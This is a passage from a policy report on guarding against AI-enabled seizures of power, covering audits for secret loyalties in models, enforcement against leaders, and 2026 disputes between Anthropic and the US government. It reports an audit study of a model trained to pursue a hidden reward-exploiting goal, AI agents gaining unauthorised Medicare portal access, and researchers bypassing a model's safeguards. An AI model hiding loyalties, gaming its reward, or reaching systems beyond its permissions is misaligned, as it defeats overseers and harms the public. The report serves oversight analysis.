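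People who dislike what a law-following AI does could normally correct it by changing the law. A reader discussing O'Keefe's early online essay *Law-Following AI 1* counted this as an advantage. That advantage would shrink if AI agents also helped to write the law. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that legal doctrine could then become more centralised and easier for the agents to reshape.

In his 2026 article, O'Keefe concedes that law-following AI can't be enough by itself. The law always has gaps, and a system that exploits one is still following the law. This is partly why he also proposed approval by Congress. A plotter may not even need to rewrite the law, because anyone who can retrain the systems can remove the requirement to follow it, so outsiders need a way to check that nobody has done so.

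### What an inspector has to see

An inspector who can only question a finished model sees what a customer sees, and a competent plotter will have made sure that customers notice nothing. To look for a secret loyalty, the inspector needs the model's weights, the data and code that produced it, and a record of which earlier systems helped to build it. Forethought recommends examining all of these except the record of earlier systems. The inspector also has to confirm that the model in service is the one that was inspected, which is easy with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them.

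Undisclosed use leaves other traces. A company knows how many chips it has and how long they ran, so an inspector can compare the total computing time with the work the company declares and ask about the remainder. Access logs would show whether an executive was using the most capable models privately. Interviews with engineers may reveal use that is missing from the records.

What inspectors find depends heavily on how much they are allowed to see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting known errors in the software that scored its answers. They asked four teams that didn't know the goal to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

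That result is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real case would be. The researchers had taught the model its goal partly through documents that described the goal, so the data contained evidence to find, and nobody had tried to remove it. The teams also knew they were examining a suspicious model. O'Keefe et al. note that researchers who study the inner workings of AI hope one day to prove that a model contains nothing that would make it deliberately misbehave. They cannot do this yet. The written reasoning that many models produce before answering is useful evidence, but it may not reflect what drove the answer.

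Audits will also wrongly flag some models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 1,000 has a secret loyalty, and that an audit catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the rest. Only about 2 percent of the flagged models would have a secret loyalty. An alarm should therefore lead to a deeper inspection and a pause in deployment, but prosecutors should wait for more evidence. A clean result is also weaker evidence than the 90 percent figure suggests, because that figure would come from tests on loyalties the testers planted, and a real plotter might be better at hiding them.

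### Who can inspect now

The European Commission currently has the strongest inspection powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate a model directly, with access that can extend to source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, fine a provider that refuses, and require a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market. This is a full audit right, because the Commission doesn't need the provider's consent. But the Act covers models on the EU market, so the Commission probably can't inspect one that an American company uses only internally.

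Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits every year from 2028. Regular audits have an advantage over the Commission's approach because nobody has to suspect anything first. But a plotter could plan around the schedule, and someone who planted a secret loyalty in a model the day after an audit would have up to a year before the next one. An auditor who checked only whether a company had followed its own safety framework would also miss a secret loyalty unless the framework required the company to look for one.

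Who hires an auditor can affect how accurate the audit is. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors routinely reported pollution just under the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked, the reports became much more accurate and the factories polluted less. AI companies have at least as much reason as these factories to prefer a lenient auditor.

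In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, chief executive Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. People who are present every day could notice a sudden change in who may use a model, which an annual auditor would probably miss. But a pledge isn't an audit right, because the company can end the arrangement, and an executive planning to seize power would want the evaluators gone. Their departure would at least be a warning if they were free to talk about it.

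On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including these two, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Even if the companies kept every promise, the accord would offer little protection against a president, who appoints the overseer and isn't subject to the audits.

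| | Who inspects | When | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The Commission or experts it appoints | When documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | EU law, backed by fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors | Every year from 2028 | State legislation |
| September pledges | Evaluators inside the company | Continuously, while the company allows it | Each company's promise |
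| White House accord | An external auditor | As the companies arrange it | A voluntary agreement |

None of these would let an outsider inspect an AI system a government had built for its own army. Forethought recommends that both the executive and the legislature acquire the technical skill to oversee advanced AI projects, and O'Keefe's congressional office would have staff cleared to study classified systems. Under either proposal, the government would have to agree to open its own projects.

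### The Medicare portal

Without inspection, the public depends on companies to find and report their own problems, which can take months. In June 2026, for example, AI agents run by OpenAI gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September.

For at least a month, and possibly three, the company therefore did not know what its own systems had done. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. California's 15-day reporting rule mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't have applied.

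The case involved no plot, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's leaders wanted the access. That makes it a favourable test of self-reporting, because the company had little reason beyond embarrassment to hide the incident. Even so, the government didn't hear about it until at least ten weeks later. If the chief executive had ordered the intrusion, the people deciding whether to report it would have been working for the culprit. One case can't show how often companies miss such incidents, and the record leaves out those that nobody found and any that a company found and kept quiet.

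In response to that summer's failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting, with a power to investigate and more visibility into how companies use AI internally. The power to investigate matters more than a reporting deadline. The deadline usually starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. An inspector who could sample the agents' logs every month might have found the Medicare access in July.

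## Who enforces the rules when the threat comes from those in charge

Precondition rules depend on penalties and enforcers just as treason law does. An inspector who finds a secret loyalty still needs a prosecutor to bring charges, a judge to hear them and police to carry out the sentence. Someone able to capture the courts could presumably capture the inspectors too, so a critic can fairly ask what precondition rules add.

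Courts can enforce a precondition rule while they are still independent, as they were on the day Dr Reeves ordered the hidden loyalty. Treason law would have to be enforced against a successful usurper who already controls the courts. The objection that a precondition rule would also go unenforced therefore succeeds only if the plotter controls the enforcers before taking the early steps.

A general or the head of a company probably couldn't block their own prosecution, since neither can appoint judges or order prosecutors to drop a case. A head of government may be able to do both. In the United States, the president can dismiss the attorney general and pardon subordinates for federal crimes, and the Justice Department has held since 1973 that it can't prosecute a sitting president.

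The earlier model can include this difference. Let e be the chance that somebody independent acts once inspectors detect a breach. For the plotter with a 0.9 chance of success, the venture is worth

(1 − ce) · 74 − ceT

If the chance of detection, c, is 0.5 and the early penalty, T, is 100, a company head who faces certain prosecution once detected (e = 1) values the venture at −13 and gives up. A president who thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that anyone will act (e = 0.2) values the venture at about 57 and goes ahead. To deter the president, e would have to exceed 0.85.

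Independent courts may also be able to do little against a president. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials, reasoning that Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

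South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from prosecution except for insurrection, and investigators arrested President Yoon Suk Yeol in January 2025 while he was still formally in office. But they did so only after the National Assembly had suspended his powers by impeaching him, and even then his guards blocked the first attempt. Investigators could arrest him because lawmakers, police and eventually his own guards stopped protecting him.

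### Constitutions without an outside enforcer

No higher authority enforces a constitution against the people who run the state, yet some constitutions last for centuries. The political scientist Barry Weingast offered an explanation in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), using a model of a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler needs the support of at least one group, so abusing both at once is risky, but the ruler can safely abuse one if the other stands by.

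In a simplified example with invented numbers, a ruler governs two groups, A and B. Victims of an abuse lose 3, a group that resists loses 1, and the ruler backs down only if both groups resist. If the ruler abuses group A, group B has lost nothing, so it avoids losing 1 by staying out. Group A knows this and doesn't resist alone.

Group B may act differently if it expects to need help later. Suppose A will help B in future only if B helps now. If the ruler turns on B next, A's help will save B 2, because B will lose 1 by resisting instead of losing 3. B loses 1 by helping A today, so helping is worthwhile if B thinks it has more than an even chance of being the next target. If both groups reason this way, the ruler expects joint resistance and leaves them alone, so the limit holds without an outside enforcer.

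The groups must also agree on what counts as an abuse, and Weingast thought this was the main obstacle. In one of his examples, England's Tories supported the Crown while it persecuted their Whig rivals, until James II turned on the Tories as well and the two parties joined to remove him. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then listed royal acts that both parties considered intolerable. It contained little about penalties, but later kings could see from it what would unite the parties against them.

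Daryl Levinson, a law professor, asked a broader question in *Parchment and Politics* (2011): why would powerful people obey constitutional limits that they could ignore? Part of his answer is that settled rules for deciding who governs help people coordinate, even when they disagree about almost everything else. People also build careers, parties and plans around existing institutions, which makes those institutions hard to replace. Courts depend on the same support because they have no army. A president who would like to ignore a ruling obeys mainly because other people would punish disobedience.

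Under this theory, precondition rules against a head of government should make a breach obvious to people who have power of their own, while they can still do something about it, rather than deter by punishment.

Clear rules matter because resistance takes several people at once. Suppose five officials must each recognise a breach for resistance to succeed. If the rule is vague and each independently has a 60 percent chance of recognising the breach, all five will do so only about 8 percent of the time. If a clearer rule raises each official's chance to 95 percent, all five will recognise it about 77 percent of the time. Under a ban on "excessive concentration of military power", officials would argue about the word "excessive". They could more easily agree that a president had broken a ban on armed robots that accept orders from one person without a second confirmation. General Zia's claim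 that he was only holding Pakistan's constitution in abeyance shows how a usurper can exploit a gap in the wording.

Publishing a report of a breach also helps, because every official then knows that the others know about it. An official who is afraid to resist alone needs to know this, and a confidential report to one senator doesn't provide that knowledge.

A leader can comply with the exact words of a clear rule and still get around its purpose. For example, a rule about robots doesn't cover a president who uses AI to find and dismiss disloyal officers. Lawmakers therefore need several specific rules, and some will be out of date by the time they are needed.

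### If AI replaces the people who would resist

In Weingast's model, resistance works because the ruler needs something from the citizens, such as their taxes, labour or military service. If AI systems supply these things, the two groups of citizens achieve nothing by resisting, even if they agree perfectly on what counts as an abuse. Resisting still lowers each group's payoff by 1, so the sensible choice is to give in.

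Forethought describes a popular president who announces a plan to use AI systems throughout the executive branch. The systems would put presidential directives first and face only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest and the media object, but judges allow the plan under pressure from the president. In Weingast's terms, the resignations fail because the president no longer needs the people who resign. They even help the president by leaving vacancies for AI systems to fill.

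People therefore need to recognise the breach when AI replaces soldiers or civil servants without approval. These workers have the most leverage over an AI system's design before it takes their jobs, so the law should require approval before the replacement happens. Parliament should pass such rules before robots make up most of the army, because after that the people who would defend its decision may have no weapons.

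Some people would keep their power to resist for longer than others. An AI-run army needs chips, data centres, electricity and repairs, and the companies and countries that supply them could refuse. Rival AI companies could help defenders. Law-following AI systems might refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers do now, at least until somebody retrained them.

Forethought also argues that today's leaders have a selfish reason to agree to limits, because none of them can be sure of ending up in control. That reason loses its force once one leader is clearly ahead. It is also weaker for a leader who can seize power soon than for an opposition party that might have to live under whoever does.

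### Enforcers a leader does not control

Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend, but they give three reasons for thinking that safeguards would still help. A leader acting alone can't remove some of them, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. Others will be harder to remove if developers implement them efficiently and argue for them convincingly. And some leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, which safeguards could prevent.

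The last reason is the most persuasive because it doesn't require the safeguards to survive a determined attack. The claim about oversight is true only of some overseers, depending on who employs them. A president can dismiss those within the executive branch, as happened to the inspectors general, but can't dismiss a committee of Congress.

| Enforcer | What a US president cannot do alone | Main weakness |
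|---|---|---|
| State governments | Dismiss their prosecutors or pardon state crimes | Little authority over the federal government |
| Congress | Dissolve it or spend money without its approval | The president's party may control it |
| Private plaintiffs | Order them to drop a case | They need money, time and an injury of their own |
| Foreign regulators | Dismiss them | No access to another country's army |
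| Technical limits with shared keys | Unlock the system with one key | The president may pressure key holders or build another system |

Having many states makes it more likely that at least one will enforce the rules. If 20 state attorneys general each had an independent 10 percent chance of suing over a breach, there would be about an 88 percent chance of at least one lawsuit. A lawsuit needs only one willing enforcer, while resistance to a coup needs many people acting at once. But attorneys general from the same party tend to act together, so the real chance is lower. States also can't prosecute federal officers for carrying out duties that federal law authorises, and Congress can override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. State enforcement is therefore much more useful against an AI company's chief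 executive than against a president.

Congress controls the money and can remove a president, but its members may prefer to protect one from their own party. After the House impeached Trump in 2021, 57 senators voted to convict him, ten fewer than the constitution requires. In South Korea, the opposition held 192 of the 300 seats and needed 200 votes to impeach Yoon. The first attempt failed because most of his party stayed away. A week later, 204 members voted to impeach, so at least 12 of them came from his own party. Weingast's theory requires people to cross party lines in this way, and it was easier in South Korea because the breach was clear. Soldiers had entered the parliament building on live television.

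Private plaintiffs can sue without a prosecutor's permission, but American courts generally hear cases only from people who have suffered a specific injury. An ordinary citizen who feared that army robots were loyal to the president would probably fail that test. Congress could extend the right to sue to particular people, such as soldiers who received an order from an uncertified system.

The European Commission's inspectors could expose a loyalty that an American company had planted in a public model, and no American official can fire them. The company would probably cooperate to keep its European customers. But the Commission has no authority over a president's military systems, and a president could threaten tariffs in response to a fine.

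Technical limits don't need a court to enforce them. For example, engineers could split the key that unlocks a military AI system among five institutions, so that retraining it requires the agreement of any three. If a leader has a 30 percent chance of pressuring each institution into agreeing, independently of the others, the leader will win over at least three about 16 percent of the time. If the chance is 60 percent, the leader will succeed about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a single key holder. Splitting the key therefore helps only if each holder is more likely to refuse than agree. Three holders could also block an urgent repair during a war, so officers would have good reason to dislike the arrangement.

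### The June 2026 export order

In these examples, the government is the danger and outsiders are the check on it. But most precondition rules would give the government more power over AI, and two disputes between Anthropic and the Trump administration in 2026 show the harm that can result.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Three days earlier, the company had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public. To be sure of complying, it switched off both models for everyone.

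The government didn't publish the order or its reasons. According to Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, the government acted on evidence that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtain information about security weaknesses in websites. Officials had a reasonable concern, because foreign spies could use a model with strong hacking skills, and a public hearing might have shown them how. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

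Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China. It had never applied one so broadly, to all foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States.

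The department soon let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026), and it withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. The withdrawal didn't settle whether export law lets the government decide who may use an AI model.

Like the rules in the previous two sections, the order acted on a dangerous capability before anyone had caused serious harm. It also worked quickly, which could matter a great deal in an emergency. But one cabinet member chose the company, set the terms and decided on the exceptions, without publishing any of it. For a few days the government picked which organisations could use one of the world's best hacking models. Nothing suggests that Lutnick wanted to concentrate power, but an official who did could use the same kind of letter.

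The episode also suggests that foreign institutions with only online access to advanced models would be a weak check on American leaders. Lutnick's letter ended such access within a day, and a president planning a self-coup could order another.

Frazier, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that Anthropic couldn't have known the rule in advance and that the department didn't apply it to companies with similar models. He wants Congress to write the rules. Anthropic had said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

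### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, concerned limits that the company had placed on the government's use of its model Claude. Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

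On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government can use to keep a supplier out of defence contracts. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

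Hegseth argued that no supplier should have a veto over the armed forces. An elected president is accountable for military decisions in a way that a company's chief executive is not, and a model that refused an instruction in battle could cost lives. The argument is stronger if the chief executive might be the one planning a coup, because a company that could switch off an army's AI would be dangerous too.

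Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law hadn't anticipated how much AI could do with surveillance. The limits on Claude's military use were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. Its terms of service were therefore not the kind of limit that Forethought thinks no leader can remove alone.

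The courts have reached opposite results under two laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the company didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk in a military procurement law concerned with sabotage by an "adversary". Her permanent injunction against that designation still stands.

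On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in that case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held that it doesn't require bad intent. The judges thought the department was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law as well.

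Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from its contracts.

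Anthropic had enough money to sue, and it won against a president in an independent court within six months. Most suppliers couldn't afford that, and Anthropic still lost the other case. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered that case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. Courts that are still independent may defer to a president who invokes national security, and someone attempting a self-coup would probably invoke it.

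Homeland Security Newswire's *From Oversight to Coercion* reports that Hegseth told Anthropic the other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and that OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of the ban. This resembles Weingast's game, in which the ruler targets one group and the other stands by, except that here the other group also won a contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did retired military officers, 149 former judges and Rozenshtein, whose work on AI and presidential power appears earlier in this report.

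Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court found it sufficient for the designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, training a model to refuse to help with a coup might also make its developer a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials warned the court that companies can't maintain safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes invites a designation.

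Congress could solve this problem by legally requiring the refusal in all military AI. A supplier that built it in would then be following the law, and the department couldn't avoid it by switching to a more cooperative company.

### A promise the company could withdraw

Anthropic also loosened one of its own limits that February. It had pledged in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Homeland Security Newswire says the company dropped its binding principles "quietly" during the clash, but the timing alone doesn't show that the Pentagon caused the change.

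There is a reasonable argument for the new policy. A company that stops while its rivals continue bears all the losses from stopping and may give the lead to a less careful competitor. Group A faces the same problem in Weingast's game when it considers resisting alone. A law that made every leading developer pause under the same conditions would remove that excuse for continuing, though developers in other countries could still continue.

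The pledge was most likely to matter when keeping it was expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to withdraw it. Nobody outside Anthropic had a legal right to enforce it. In the same week, the company kept its two limits on military use at the risk of losing much of its business. Its leaders could have made the opposite decision in both cases, and no regulator could have stopped them.
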